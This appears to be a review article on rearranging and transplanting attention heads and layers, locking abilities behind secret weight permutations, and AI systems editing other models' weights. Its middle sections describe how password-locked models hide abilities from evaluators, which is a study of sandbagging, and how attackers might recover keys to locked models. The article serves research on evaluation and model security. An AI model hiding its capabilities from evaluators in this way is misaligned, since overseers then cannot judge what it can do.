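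These results suggest that neighbouring layers are nearly interchangeable, but that depends on the test. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) compares two tests. In the copying test, one layer's parameters overwrite another's, so one computation runs twice and the other is lost. In the exchange test, the two layers swap positions and both still run. Garcia measures the effect as the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the edit, which is 0 if nothing changes, and treats values below 0.05 as negligible.

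| Measurement | Qwen 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest divergence for any pair, copying | 0.171 | 0.005 |
| Smallest divergence for any pair, exchanging | 0.056 | 0.001 |
| Rise in perplexity after removing three layers chosen by the copying test | 48.1% | 39.1% |
| Rise in perplexity after removing three layers chosen by the exchange test | 10.2% | 40.3% |

In Qwen 3 8B, among layers up to three apart, replacing one layer with another always caused a noticeable change, but swapping some pairs had much less effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, for which the figures cover only adjacent layers, most pairs could be either replaced or swapped without a noticeable change. A claim that two layers "do the same thing" therefore needs to specify whether they were tested by replacement or by swapping.

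Averaging two layers can do far more damage than removing one of them. In GPT-2 Medium, an older model with 24 layers, averaging layers 4 and 5 raised perplexity by 677%, whereas removing layer 5 raised it by 5.1%. Yet these two layers were the most similar pair in the model under the copying test. This is possible because the symmetries allow two layers to compute nearly the same thing with differently arranged weights, and averaging those weights may produce a layer that computes something else.

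Coarse edits can also affect abilities unevenly. After Garcia removed one layer from Qwen 3 8B, its score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 66.2% to 49.6%. Its score on WinoGrande, which tests common sense, was essentially unchanged. But Garcia deleted the layer rather than moving it, and chose it for its small overall effect, not to target a particular ability.

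### Single heads in GPT-2 Medium

Garcia also copied single heads between layers, using five pairs of similar layers in GPT-2 Medium, which has 16 heads per layer. For each of the 80 heads, Garcia overwrote all four of its matrices with those of the head in the other layer and measured the divergence, which was always below 0.005. For layers 4 and 5 it averaged 0.0015, about 1/24 of the effect of copying the whole layer.

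Garcia takes this to mean that the heads in these layers are uniformly similar. A simpler explanation is that most single heads hardly matter, so overwriting one with almost anything has little effect. Ablating the same 80 heads would help distinguish the two explanations, but the experiment doesn't include that comparison. The pairing of heads is another reason for doubt, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Garcia suggests that head 14, the most similar head in three of the five pairs, may have a generic function that neighbouring layers share, but head 14 in one layer has no special connection to head 14 in the next.

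The measurement could also miss a selective effect, because Garcia averaged over 100 varied prompts and a head that matters only for arithmetic would barely affect the average. When Garcia copied whole layers between positions 4 and 5, the average divergence was 0.036, but the largest was 0.25. The head swaps show that GPT-2 Medium tolerates losing one head's normal parameters on ordinary text, but they provide no evidence about individual abilities.

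### Copying a head from a later checkpoint

A moved head is more likely to work if its new location already suits it. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) transplanted a head from a fully trained model into the same position in a copy of the model saved early in training (an early checkpoint).

The experiments used Pythia models and unfinished sentences that mention one person once and another twice. In one example, Mary and John go to a shop, and the text breaks off as John hands a drink to someone. The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears once. For a period early in training, the models rank the repeated name higher. At its worst point, after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model ranks the right name higher in only 32% of the sentences.

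In the fully trained model, one head places 93% of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's score. At the worst point, the head places less than 1% of its attention there. Dahiya and Blondin copied the trained head's query, key, value and output parameters into the early checkpoint and changed nothing else. The table gives the average score of the right name minus that of the repeated name.

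| Model | Early checkpoint | With the copied head | Fully trained | Share of gap closed | Share closed by eight random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.75 | +0.85 | +3.79 | 35% | −5% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.70 | +1.88 | +3.09 | 68% | 11% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.54 | +0.98 | +3.23 | 41% | 6% |

With the copied head, the three models preferred the right name in 69%, 89% and 81% of the sentences. Copying eight random heads instead had little effect, which rules out a general benefit from mature parameters. It doesn't show that the chosen head is the only useful one, because the random sets excluded the 20 heads that most directly raise the right name's score. In the 410M model, copying the chosen head along with the eight heads that most strongly promote the right name closed 88% of the gap.

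Dahiya and Blondin multiplied the early head's output by up to 16, but the 160M model still chose the right name only 36% of the time. The early head hadn't yet learned to attend to the repeated name, and amplifying its output doesn't change where it attends. Copying in the mature head's parameters let it attend to that name.

The head also needs suitable input. When the researchers altered the output of the first feed-forward block in the trained 160M model, the head's attention to the second mention fell from 93% to 68%. Almost none of this effect reached the head directly, so it must have passed through other components. The early checkpoint apparently had enough of this supporting computation for the head to work, though not as well as in the trained model.

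An earlier paper, *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024), shows what happens when that support is missing. It studies a small model that learns to fill in missing entries of a matrix, and whose error stays high for a while and then drops suddenly. The researchers copied query, key and value matrices from after the drop into a checkpoint from before it, and the error hardly changed. Before the drop, the model was just copying its input, and attention contributed almost nothing to the answer. The transplant also left the old output matrices in place, so the new heads had no matching output matrices to pass on the information they gathered.

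Both experiments moved parameters, whereas *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) exchanges attention patterns between two checkpoints while they run on the same prompts. Using the other checkpoint's patterns in the middle layers transferred roughly 60–70% of the difference in how cues in a prompt affect the answer, and answers to prompts without such cues stayed correct. Swapping patterns in random sets of layers outside the relevant region transferred less than 30%. Where the heads attend can therefore account for much of a behaviour, but this intervention needs a second model to supply patterns for every prompt, so it cannot be stored as a weight edit.

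### Why aligning heads helps to transfer a skill

Copying a head between checkpoints from the same training run is easy because the heads' positions correspond. In models with different training histories, their positions may not correspond, which causes problems for task arithmetic, a popular method for transferring skills. Task arithmetic subtracts a model's parameters before fine-tuning from its parameters afterwards and adds the difference to another model.

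Suppose a head's attention depends on the product of one query number and one key number, and these are 2 and 3, giving 6. Fine-tuning raises the query number to 3 and the product to 9, so the change to transfer is +1 on the query number. A second model has a query number of 4 and a key number of 1.5. Their product is also 6, so its head behaves identically, but adding 1 to its query number gives 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 instead of 9. Halving the second model's query number and doubling its key number doesn't change its behaviour, and the same addition then gives 3 × 3 = 9.

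The order of the heads matters in the same way. If head 3 in one model does the job of head 7 in the other, adding the change from the first model's head 3 to the second model's head 3 modifies the wrong head. Alignment means choosing the equivalent arrangement of one model that is closest to the other before adding the change.

Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, first match whole heads and then reorder the numbers within each matched pair. Earlier methods treated all the heads in a layer as one large matrix, so they could mix rows from different heads. Rinaldi and colleagues call this problem head contamination. They match heads by comparing the singular values of each head's matrices. These values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions, and they don't depend on the order of its rows.

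They tested the method on two versions of an image model pretrained on different datasets. On house numbers, the unaligned change lowered the newer version's accuracy by 22 points, while the aligned change raised it by 3.6. On satellite images, the unaligned change lowered accuracy by 7.6 points and the aligned change raised it by 5.0. Pairing the heads in their original order, with the rest of the method in place, gave gains of only 0.2 and 2.2 points. Matching the right heads therefore made a clear difference, though the final gains were modest and the evidence comes only from classification tasks.

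For reasoning in language models, the benefit of alignment was much smaller. Horoi, Cho and colleagues used three descendants of Llama 3.1 8B in *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025). They subtracted the parameters of Meta's instruction-tuned version from those of Nemotron-Nano, a reasoning model that Nvidia built on it, and added the difference to Tulu 3, which a separate group had tuned from the same base model. Tulu 3 averaged 29.3% on six hard mathematics and science benchmarks. Adding the difference without alignment raised its average to 63.3%. When the models were aligned first, the average rose to 63.8% or 64.4%, depending on the alignment method.

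So almost all of the improvement came from adding the new parameters. Horoi and colleagues rotated and rescaled the numbers inside each head without reordering the heads, and most of the extra gain came from the rotations. They also looked for a better order for the units in the feed-forward blocks, but when they compared weights, the existing order was always best. They suggest that the models hadn't diverged enough for their units to need reordering, which is plausible for models with a common ancestor.

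The transfer also lowered Tulu 3's average on five other benchmarks from 46.4% to about 39%, with or without alignment. Which abilities declined depended on the kind of alignment. Without alignment, the score for following instructions fell from 83.5% to 59.7%. With alignment based on the models' activations, that score fell only to 80.1%, but the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 28.3% to 12.5%.

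Li and Shen extend alignment to models that weren't derived from a common model. They match heads by the two products of weight matrices that determine their behaviour, so heads that behave alike can be matched even if their weights are scaled differently. They then adjust both models towards each other. Blending two aligned models barely raised error on ordinary text when the models had 160 million parameters, and raised it slightly when they had billions.

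Copying without alignment can work between closely related models, but the evidence is limited. In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) copied 8 to 128 whole attention and feed-forward matrices between two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 model. In the best case for answers of up to 128 tokens, the weaker version's mathematics score rose from 16% to 26%. That is only five more correct answers on a 50-question test, and they highlight the best of five transplant sizes.

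### Can rearrangement alone target one ability?

The clearest successes in moving heads use parameters from another model or checkpoint. Rearranging the parameters within one model offers fewer options. Symmetric moves have no effect. Other moves can probably impair an ability, because swapping the output slice of one of the mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B with another head's should disrupt it about as much as ablation does. But the swap would also disturb the other head and add two unplanned vectors to the residual stream, so there is little reason to expect it to be more selective than ablation. The main difference is that the swap destroys no information, so repeating it restores the original model.

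Moving heads seems even less likely to improve an ability. A head would have to be more useful in a new position than in the one where it was trained, and none of these experiments found a head like that.

This argument relies partly on mechanism because none of these studies runs the direct experiment, which would swap parts of a few chosen heads within an ordinary language model and then measure both the target ability and a range of others. Llama 3.1 8B has 15,872 possible swaps of two output slices within a layer, so testing them all would take about 15 times as many evaluations as ablating each head once. A smaller test could swap slices only for heads already linked to arithmetic and compare the result with ablating the same heads. The result would apply to ordinary models, which learn to work in a single arrangement, but not to models deliberately trained to work in two.

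## Can a secret rearrangement lock an ability inside open weights?

In small models, it can. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes Tiered Language Models (TLMs), which are trained to work in two arrangements of the same parameters. Anyone who downloads the files gets the public arrangement, which behaves like an ordinary language model. Someone who also has the key, a secret list of swaps, can swap the listed heads and neurons to get a model with extra abilities.

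A developer with a risky model can usually either suppress the risky ability before release or keep the model on its own servers. Suppression denies the ability to every user and often fails against determined ones. A TLM is meant to let the developer release the weights openly while restricting access to the risky ability. So far, the locked abilities have been harmless ones, such as Spanish, and researchers have tried few attacks on the lock.

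### What the key changes

The secret key is a list of pairs of units in different layers. Applying it swaps the two units in each pair without changing any of their weights. A unit is either an attention head or a single neuron in a feed-forward block, together with the weights that feed into the neuron and those that carry its output back to the residual stream. The secret key is unrelated to the key vectors and key matrices inside a head.

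Most of the units on the list are neurons, and the listed units together hold about 5% of the model's parameters. In timing tests, the key for a model with 180 million parameters swapped two pairs of heads and 878 pairs of neurons. The key for a model with 650 million parameters swapped five pairs of heads and 2,742 pairs of neurons. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what moving heads alone could lock.

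A developer can't add such a key to a finished model, because each unit depends on the layers around it. El Feghali and colleagues showed this by making random swaps of the same kind in Qwen 3 8B. Swaps involving 5% of the parameters lowered its MMLU score from 74.7% to 50.8%, roughly halving its lead over random guessing (25%).

Fine-tuning doesn't fully repair the damage. The researchers also applied a key to an ordinary model with 180 million parameters and trained the moved units on two billion tokens of Spanish. The model's error on English text started above 5 nats, compared with about 3.1 for a TLM of that size with its key applied. The error fell during training but stayed above the TLM's.

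### Training for two arrangements

The first stage trains a new model on English web text. At each step, the researchers run the model in its public arrangement, apply the key and run it again, which gives two errors and two sets of gradients. The parameters that the key moves, called tier parameters, follow only the gradients from the keyed arrangement. All the others follow the average of the two:

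`tier parameters: gradient of error_keyed`

`all other parameters: ½ · gradient of error_public + ½ · gradient of error_keyed`

Suppose the key moves a head from layer 3 to layer 10. Training adjusts this head only to be useful in layer 10, but in the public arrangement the head still sits in layer 3 and adds its output to the stream there. Training can reduce the public model's error only by changing the other 95% of the parameters, so the public model learns to depend less on this head. Later changes to the head then disturb the public model less.

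The second stage teaches the private ability. El Feghali and colleagues freeze the other parameters and train only the tier parameters, using private data in the keyed arrangement. Since the public model still contains the tier parameters, these changes could affect it too. Training therefore minimises

`error_keyed(private text) + β · KL(public model before ‖ public model now)`

The second term penalises any change in the public model's next-token probabilities on public text since the end of the first stage. The main experiments set β to 0.1. A smaller β lets the keyed model learn the private data better but allows more drift from earlier behaviour.

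Calculating the penalty requires a frozen copy of the public model. The researchers also tried replacing the penalty with ordinary training on public text in both arrangements. This saved memory and improved the keyed model's Spanish, but it preserved the public model slightly less well and was less reliable with several keys.

A key can't lock an ability that the model learns from the first-stage text, because both arrangements learn from that text. To lock knowledge of virology, for example, a developer would have to keep virology out of the first-stage text and then add it in the second stage. An ability that emerges from general text would be much harder to lock.

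### What the key unlocked

In the first experiment, the 650M model trained on four billion tokens of Spanish. With the key, its error on Spanish text fell steadily while its error on English stayed stable. Without the key, its error on Spanish didn't improve. The keyed model's Spanish was still weak. Given the Spanish for "The capital of Spain is", it continued with "one of the cities of the province of Madrid", while the public model just repeated fragments of the prompt. Training on Portuguese gave similar results.

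The second experiment used Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with model answers. Another language model judged the responses to a standard set of instructions. The keyed model's win rate rose from about 50% to above 85% within 500 training steps, while the public model's fell to about 15%. A win rate depends on the opponent, which El Feghali and colleagues don't name when they describe the test. The two rates add up to about 100%, so the judge may have compared the two arrangements with each other. If so, the result would show that the key makes a large difference, but not that the keyed model is a good assistant.

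In the clearest test, the researchers wrote biographies of 400 fictitious people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary, and trained the 180M model on them about 25 times. They then gave the model three facts about a person and asked for the fourth. The model recalled every fact when it had the key, but never gave an exact answer without it.

A model can also have several keys. El Feghali and colleagues trained a 180M-parameter model with three keys, each moving a different 5% of the parameters, and taught it German, Turkish and Spanish in turn. A user with the second key also gets the first, and can therefore use both German and Turkish. The model largely retained the earlier languages as it learned each new one, and the public model's error varied by less than 0.005 nats.

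### Training cost and key size

Running both arrangements at every step roughly doubles the computation needed for pretraining. Doing a keyed run only once every 20 steps adds about 5%, and the keyed model does almost as well on public text. After private training, its error on Spanish hardly depended on how frequent the keyed runs had been. These results come from tests at 180M parameters, while the main experiments used a keyed run at every step.

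The public model also needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same error. If both figures apply, training takes about 11% more computation in total.

The key is tiny because it lists only positions, not parameter values. The researchers compared it with a LoRA adapter they trained, a small set of extra parameters that learned Spanish about as well. For the 180M model, the adapter takes up 3 MiB and the key about 6 KiB. For a model with 100 billion parameters, they estimate 1.9 GiB for the adapter and 266 KiB for the key. These key sizes assume the most compact possible encoding, and the key files they actually used are larger.

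The number of ways to choose *k* swaps among *N* units is

`N! / ((N − 2k)! · 2^k · k!)`

With four heads and one swap, there are six possible keys. The compact key for the 180M model takes about 48,000 bits, so there are roughly 2^48,000 possibilities. An attacker could not try them all and would need a shortcut.

### Attacks on the lock

El Feghali and colleagues tested three attacks on 180M-scale models that had learned invented biographies or other private data. The two attacks that tried to recover private knowledge used only the biographies.

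In the first, an attacker had half of the biographies and fine-tuned the public model on them. The model soon memorised that half but recalled none of the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. Models that had never seen any of the biographies gave the same result, so fine-tuning didn't release the stored facts.

In the second, the attacker knows part of the key. The researchers applied random subsets of the correct swaps and found that accuracy stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of them, then rose steeply. This is encouraging, but an attacker could use a more sensitive measure than accuracy. If each correct swap slightly raised the probability the model gave to a private fact the attacker already knew, the attacker might find the swaps step by step. Near-zero accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the right answer can become steadily more probable long before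 it is the model's first choice.

The third attack uses the size of the weights, because after private training the neurons on the key's list tend to have smaller weights than the others. An attacker who knew how many neurons were on the list and chose those with the smallest weights would be right about 54% of the time, compared with roughly 5% for random choices. This greatly narrows the search, though it doesn't reveal which neurons form pairs.

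An attacker could do better with a copy of the model from before private training. The second stage changes only the tier parameters, so comparing the two copies would show which units the key moves. A developer who wants to protect the key should therefore keep the earlier copy secret. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested structured searches for the key or attacks that analyse the model's activations, and they offer no proof of security.

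### Passwords in the prompt

A simpler lock puts the secret in the prompt. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming, a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters imitated one with one billion. The researchers wanted to know whether evaluators could uncover abilities that a model hides, not to build a secure lock.

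Fine-tuning could often unlock the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer contains less information. Demonstrations from one area usually unlocked others too, even when each had its own password.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct attempts, can also work for an attacker who has no good answers but can recognise them. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming, but did worse on difficult mathematics because the locked model produced too few correct attempts to reward. In a toy task, models trained with the lock from the start could still be unlocked, but needed two to four times as many examples as models locked by fine-tuning.

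Fine-tuning doesn't always recover a hidden ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports password-locked models on which fine-tuning recovered little of the ability, but another method that changes the weights recovered most of it.

A password lock is weak because the password changes only the model's input. The same arrangement of weights must be able to perform the hidden task, so an attacker only has to make the model perform it without the password. In a TLM, private training never teaches the public arrangement to perform the task, which is a good reason to expect a stronger lock.

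The experiments don't yet establish this, because Greenblatt and colleagues tried to unlock skills, while El Feghali and colleagues tried to unlock separate facts. A good programming answer can prompt a model to use a skill it already has, but one person's salary gives no clue to another's. A fairer test would fine-tune the public arrangement of the Spanish TLM on a little Spanish and check whether it learns faster than a model that never went through private training.

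### Scrambled models and locked hardware

Other schemes use a key to protect a whole model from theft. *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) reorders the entries of the residual stream and rearranges the weights to match. A user with the key reorders the input the same way and reverses the reordering at the end to get the original output. Without the key, GPT-2's perplexity rose from about 49 to the order of ten million.

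This method works on finished models because it uses one of the symmetries that leave a model's behaviour unchanged. But fine-tuning without the key recovered part of the performance. GPT-2 reached 86.2% accuracy at classifying film reviews, compared with 93.7% with the key and about 50% from guessing.

Hardware can hold the key instead. In *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the model's owner shuffles values inside one feed-forward block, and a chip with the right key puts them back in order.

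The method needs no retraining, and the researchers tested it on four already trained models with four to eight billion parameters. Wrong keys made all four unusable. A 7,168-bit key added less than 0.1% to the computation. Attackers who had access to a working copy's outputs restored at most 86% of the shuffled positions with the smallest keys and at most 38% with the largest. Li and colleagues note that an attacker with enough computing power might train a replacement for the whole locked block.

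*TransLinkGuard* (2024) also relies on hardware. Its rearranged weights work only when a secure part of the user's device authorises each request. Such schemes have often failed when the protected model was derived from a public one. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, used the public original to break several published methods that reorder or rescale weights.

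*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) describes a lock that scrambles the residual stream just before the final matrix turns it into scores. The correct key reverses the scrambling, and requests without a key get only a marker that the answer is blocked. Separate keys for general use, programming and mathematics unlocked their own type of task for 91–96% of prompts and the wrong type for at most 10%. The scrambling code slowed the models by about 40%. The lock works only while that code is in place, and anyone with the model's files can delete it, so the method suits a company's own servers but not open weights.

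The schemes differ mainly in what they lock and where the secret acts:

| Scheme | Can lock a finished model? | What it locks | Where the secret acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Feghali and colleagues | No | Abilities added in the second stage | Positions of heads and neurons |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Yes, by fine-tuning | Chosen abilities | The prompt |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | The whole model | Order of entries throughout the model |
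| Li and colleagues | Yes | The whole model | The chip |
| Khan | Yes, by fine-tuning | The whole model, by type of task | The server's software |

### Leaked keys and withheld parameters

A developer can't change the key to a TLM that people have already downloaded. All users with the same level of access share one key, so a single leak would unlock every copy. A key of a few kilobytes is easy to post online, and a user could also apply it and publish the rearranged model. Leaks don't matter for research models such as McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, one of a later series with 20 to 650 million parameters, which comes with its key so that others can study both arrangements.

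A developer could put an ability in an adapter and give that only to authorised users, instead of locking the ability inside the public files. El Feghali and colleagues object that adapters are larger, make it harder to run a model for many users, and keep some parameters hidden from outside researchers. But an adapter can leak only if someone who has it passes it on. A TLM has the same weakness, and it also puts the locked ability in every public copy, where an attacker can search for the key indefinitely. Withholding the parameters seems safer for a dangerous ability.

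*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into pretraining. The model has a small extra feed-forward module for each sensitive subject. Text on a sensitive subject always updates that subject's module but updates the shared parameters only some of the time, so much of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. Removing the module removes most of that knowledge.

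They tested the method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Without the relevant module, the model performed much like one that had never seen the sensitive text, and it resisted fine-tuning about as well. Across models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger models lost more of the removed ability, while other abilities stayed close to normal.

The largest TLM has 650 million parameters, less than a seventh as many. El Feghali and colleagues say models of this size are too small to test truly sensitive abilities. Larger models might separate the two arrangements less well or leak private knowledge in new ways. Training a TLM with a few billion parameters on the same four subjects would allow a direct comparison between locking an ability inside a model and leaving it out.

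## Can an AI system find and make such edits itself?

An AI system can find and make such edits itself for at least one kind of failure. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had edited a far smaller model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the small model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. They call this "weight-space programming". The edit changed only feed-forward blocks, but when a second group gave Astra a similar task later that month, most of the edits it produced changed attention.

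### Editing out a thinking loop

Qwen 3.5 0.8B writes out its reasoning before it answers and often gets stuck repeating the same few lines. On MATH-500, 93% of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. It finished only the other 7%, which is close to the share it got right. Astra didn't have to find this problem on its own, because the model's documentation warns about loops. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) also points out that Astra's prompt mentioned loops as a possible issue, though not how to fix them.

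Astra worked in a Python session with the small model's weights loaded. It could also request up to 50 runs of the model, each on a batch of questions. The session took 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during a service outage (Franzen, 2026, *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*).

Barry (2026) explains the search step by step in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* Astra first wrote four pairs of short texts, each pair containing a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran all eight texts through the model and took the difference between the two groups' average residual streams, much as Su and colleagues do for a concept vector. This difference, scaled to length one, is the loop direction `u`.

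Astra then edited the output matrices of the feed-forward blocks in layers 15 and 19. Each matrix has one column for each of 3,584 neurons, and a neuron adds its column to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. The edit changes column `w_j` to

`w_j − α · (u · w_j) · u`

This multiplies the part of the column that lies along `u` by 1 − α and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose `u` is (1, 0) and a column is (0.2, 0.7). With α = 1, the column becomes (0, 0.7), and the neuron no longer pushes towards looping. With α = 6, it becomes (−1.0, 0.7), and the neuron pushes five times as hard in the opposite direction.

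Astra tried several versions on practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All neurons, α = 1 | 33% |
| All neurons, α = 2 | 43% |
| All neurons, α = 3 | 48% |
| A random direction instead of `u` | 12.5% |
| 64 neurons per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

It kept the last version, which changes 131,072 weights (2 × 64 × 1,024). The share of MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33%. GSM8K accuracy rose from 13.8% to 67.1%, and the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%.

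The search may not be reliable. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) notes that Takehi and colleagues ran Astra once for each budget and that a larger budget didn't always help. With a budget of 25 runs of the model instead of 50, MATH-500 accuracy reached only 14.1%. The IFEval score was also lower with 25 runs than with 10.

### How much of this is activation steering?

On 17 November, Wang and colleagues replied that the edit is a known technique in another form. Activation steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream while a model runs. Every column that Astra changed moved by some multiple of `u`, so a list `v` with one number per neuron describes the whole change to a matrix `W`. If `h` holds the neurons' activity at the current token, the edited block adds

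`(W + u·vᵀ) · h = W·h + (v · h) · u`

The first term is what the original block added. The second is a push along `u`, and its strength, `v · h`, depends on which neurons are active. Wang and colleagues call Astra's edit a special case of context-dependent steering, because simple steering pushes equally hard at every token. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* shows that in four recorded loops, the push was about two to four times as large inside the loop as in the rest of the same answer.

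Wang and colleagues also improved the edit by training the vector that sets its strength. They credit Astra with one good choice, finding the direction from short invented texts, which worked substantially better than using the small model's real answers.

Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a competent researcher would have tried the same steps. Honnibal (2026) objects in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra fixed the Qwen model by writing Python programs, whereas other experiments in the same post had it read raw numbers.

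Barry automated the longest part of the search. Finding `u` took Astra 15 minutes, but choosing the neurons and the strength took about eight hours. Barry used a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to find the smallest `v` that pushes looping tokens away from `u` and barely moves productive ones. Each solution took about a minute. The resulting edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's in the same test. An edit using a direction that a simple repetition detector found in the model's real answers still scored 47.8%. But Barry kept the two layers Astra had chosen and already knew that a single direction could stop the loops.

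These objections undermine the idea that Astra understood the raw weights in some new way. They don't change the scores or the fact that an AI system chose a suitable technique, tested it and produced a lasting weight edit.

Astra's ability to interpret trained weights was uneven in the other experiments too. Maier reports that it correctly identified every attention head that copies earlier text in three small language models, using a method published by Elhage and colleagues. But it failed all four times it had to use only the weights to pick out a model trained to flatter users.

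### A census, a repair objective and a held-out test

Fan, He and colleagues (*Keel*, 2026) had Astra repair Qwen 3.5 0.8B and Qwen 3.5 2B, which had the same looping failure on questions about images. Their method, Keel, surrounds the AI editor with checks that make a useful edit more likely.

The first step is a failure census, in which the software runs the unedited model on 512 practice questions and records how it fails. An answer counts as a loop if it reaches the 16,384-token limit and its last 6,000 characters compress to less than 15% of their size, as very repetitive text does. In the 0.8B model, 46.9% of answers reached the limit, and 84.6% of those ended in a loop. In the 2B model, the figures were 29.3% and 70.7%.

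The second step is to give the editor a repair objective, which is to reduce the share of answers that reach the limit without significantly lowering accuracy. Asking for higher accuracy directly works badly because a test on a few hundred questions has a standard error of about three points, as large as the gain an editor might achieve. Changes in looping are much easier to measure. In the session that produced the main 0.8B edit, the loop share fell by more than two standard errors in 18 of 31 comparisons, while accuracy rose by more than two standard errors in only one. Of five editors that received neither the census nor the objective, four submitted no edit.

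Finally, several editors work independently, and the software tests each submitted edit on 1,000 questions that no editor has seen. An edit passes if the share of answers reaching the limit falls by more than two standard errors and accuracy rises by any amount. The software keeps the most accurate edit that passes. If the best two change different matrices, it also tests them together, and on the 2B model it kept this combination.

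The evidence that the repair objective helps comes only from the smaller model, where all three editors that had the objective and could see the images produced a passing edit. On the 2B model, neither of the two editors with the objective produced one, and the winning combination came from two editors that had only the census.

Fan and colleagues then tested the models on six image benchmarks, ranging from mathematics to finding a button in a screenshot. The table gives average accuracy. A presence penalty makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. Budget forcing ends the reasoning shortly before the limit and prompts the model for an answer.

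| Version | 0.8B model | 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.2% | 65.2% |
| Presence penalty | 52.7% | 70.3% |
| Budget forcing | 53.5% | 71.3% |
| Attention edit alone | 51.9% | 70.4% |
| Earlier edit by Takehi and colleagues | 55.0% | – |
| Final version of Keel | 56.1% | 72.3% |

The attention edits clearly helped, but alone they gained less than budget forcing, which changes no weights. The final 2B version combines the attention edit with budget forcing and beats budget forcing alone by about one point. The final 0.8B version contains no attention edit. It adds further feed-forward changes to the edit by Takehi and colleagues, and its 1.1-point lead over that edit could be due to chance.

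The edits also shorten answers. The 0.8B attention edit saved an average of 1,200 tokens per answer, and the 2B edit saved 840.

### Where the editors found the loops

Six of the 24 layers in these models have ordinary attention heads. The other 18 use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing the current token with each of them. Both kinds of layer have an output matrix that writes to the residual stream.

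On both models, most editors independently chose to change these output matrices in the middle layers. The main 0.8B edit halves the attention output along a loop direction in layers 8 to 22, with a separate direction for each layer. Its editor had used 128 practice questions to test whether these directions cause looping. Removing them from the attention outputs lowered the loop share by 31 points. Strengthening them raised it by 19 points, and changing a random direction by the same amount had little effect. Most of the benefit came from the linear-attention layers rather than ordinary heads.

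Removing the direction from the feed-forward outputs raised the loop share by 25 points. Yet Astra's earlier edit reduced loops in the same model by changing feed-forward outputs. The two edits used different directions, layers and strengths, which may explain the opposite results. But if edits in two parts of a network can both stop a failure, a successful edit in one part doesn't prove that the failure starts there.

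Fan and colleagues also ran a second round on the repaired 0.8B model. The best edit changed six numbers, one in each of six linear-attention heads, which made those heads' running summaries decay eight times as fast. Average accuracy rose from 51.9% to 53.4%.

### Strengthening a single head

One of the two edits in the winning 2B combination is a pure head gain. The editor multiplied the output slice of head 4 in layer 19 by 1.5. In this model, each head's mixture has 256 entries and the residual stream has 2,048, so the edit changed 256 × 2,048 = 524,288 weights, about 0.03% of the model.

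The editor tested a gain of 1.5, which raised accuracy on its diagnostic questions by 7.81 points, and a gain of 0.5, which lowered it by the same amount. Strengthening the neighbouring head 5 with a change of equal size also lowered accuracy. The effect therefore seems to depend on this particular head and not on a larger attention output in general.

The perfect symmetry is less impressive than it looks. Fan and colleagues don't give the number of diagnostic questions, but 7.81 points would be a net change of 10 answers if there were 128 questions, or 20 if there were 256. The editor had also rejected several neurons, directions and other heads before choosing this head, and that selection may have inflated the result.

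The gain was smaller in larger tests, and a realistic estimate is about three points. On 2,560 other practice questions, the editor measured a rise in accuracy from 63.9% to 67.0%, while the share of answers ending in a loop fell from 16.3% to 9.6%. On the 1,000 held-out questions, accuracy rose by 2.9 points, with a standard error of 1.4.

Even so, this is better evidence that strengthening a head can help than Su and colleagues' earlier attempt to improve Llama's reasoning, where the gain was within the noise. The head probably helps the 2B model avoid entering a loop, but the editor concluded that the edit doesn't restore the model's use of the image once a loop has begun.

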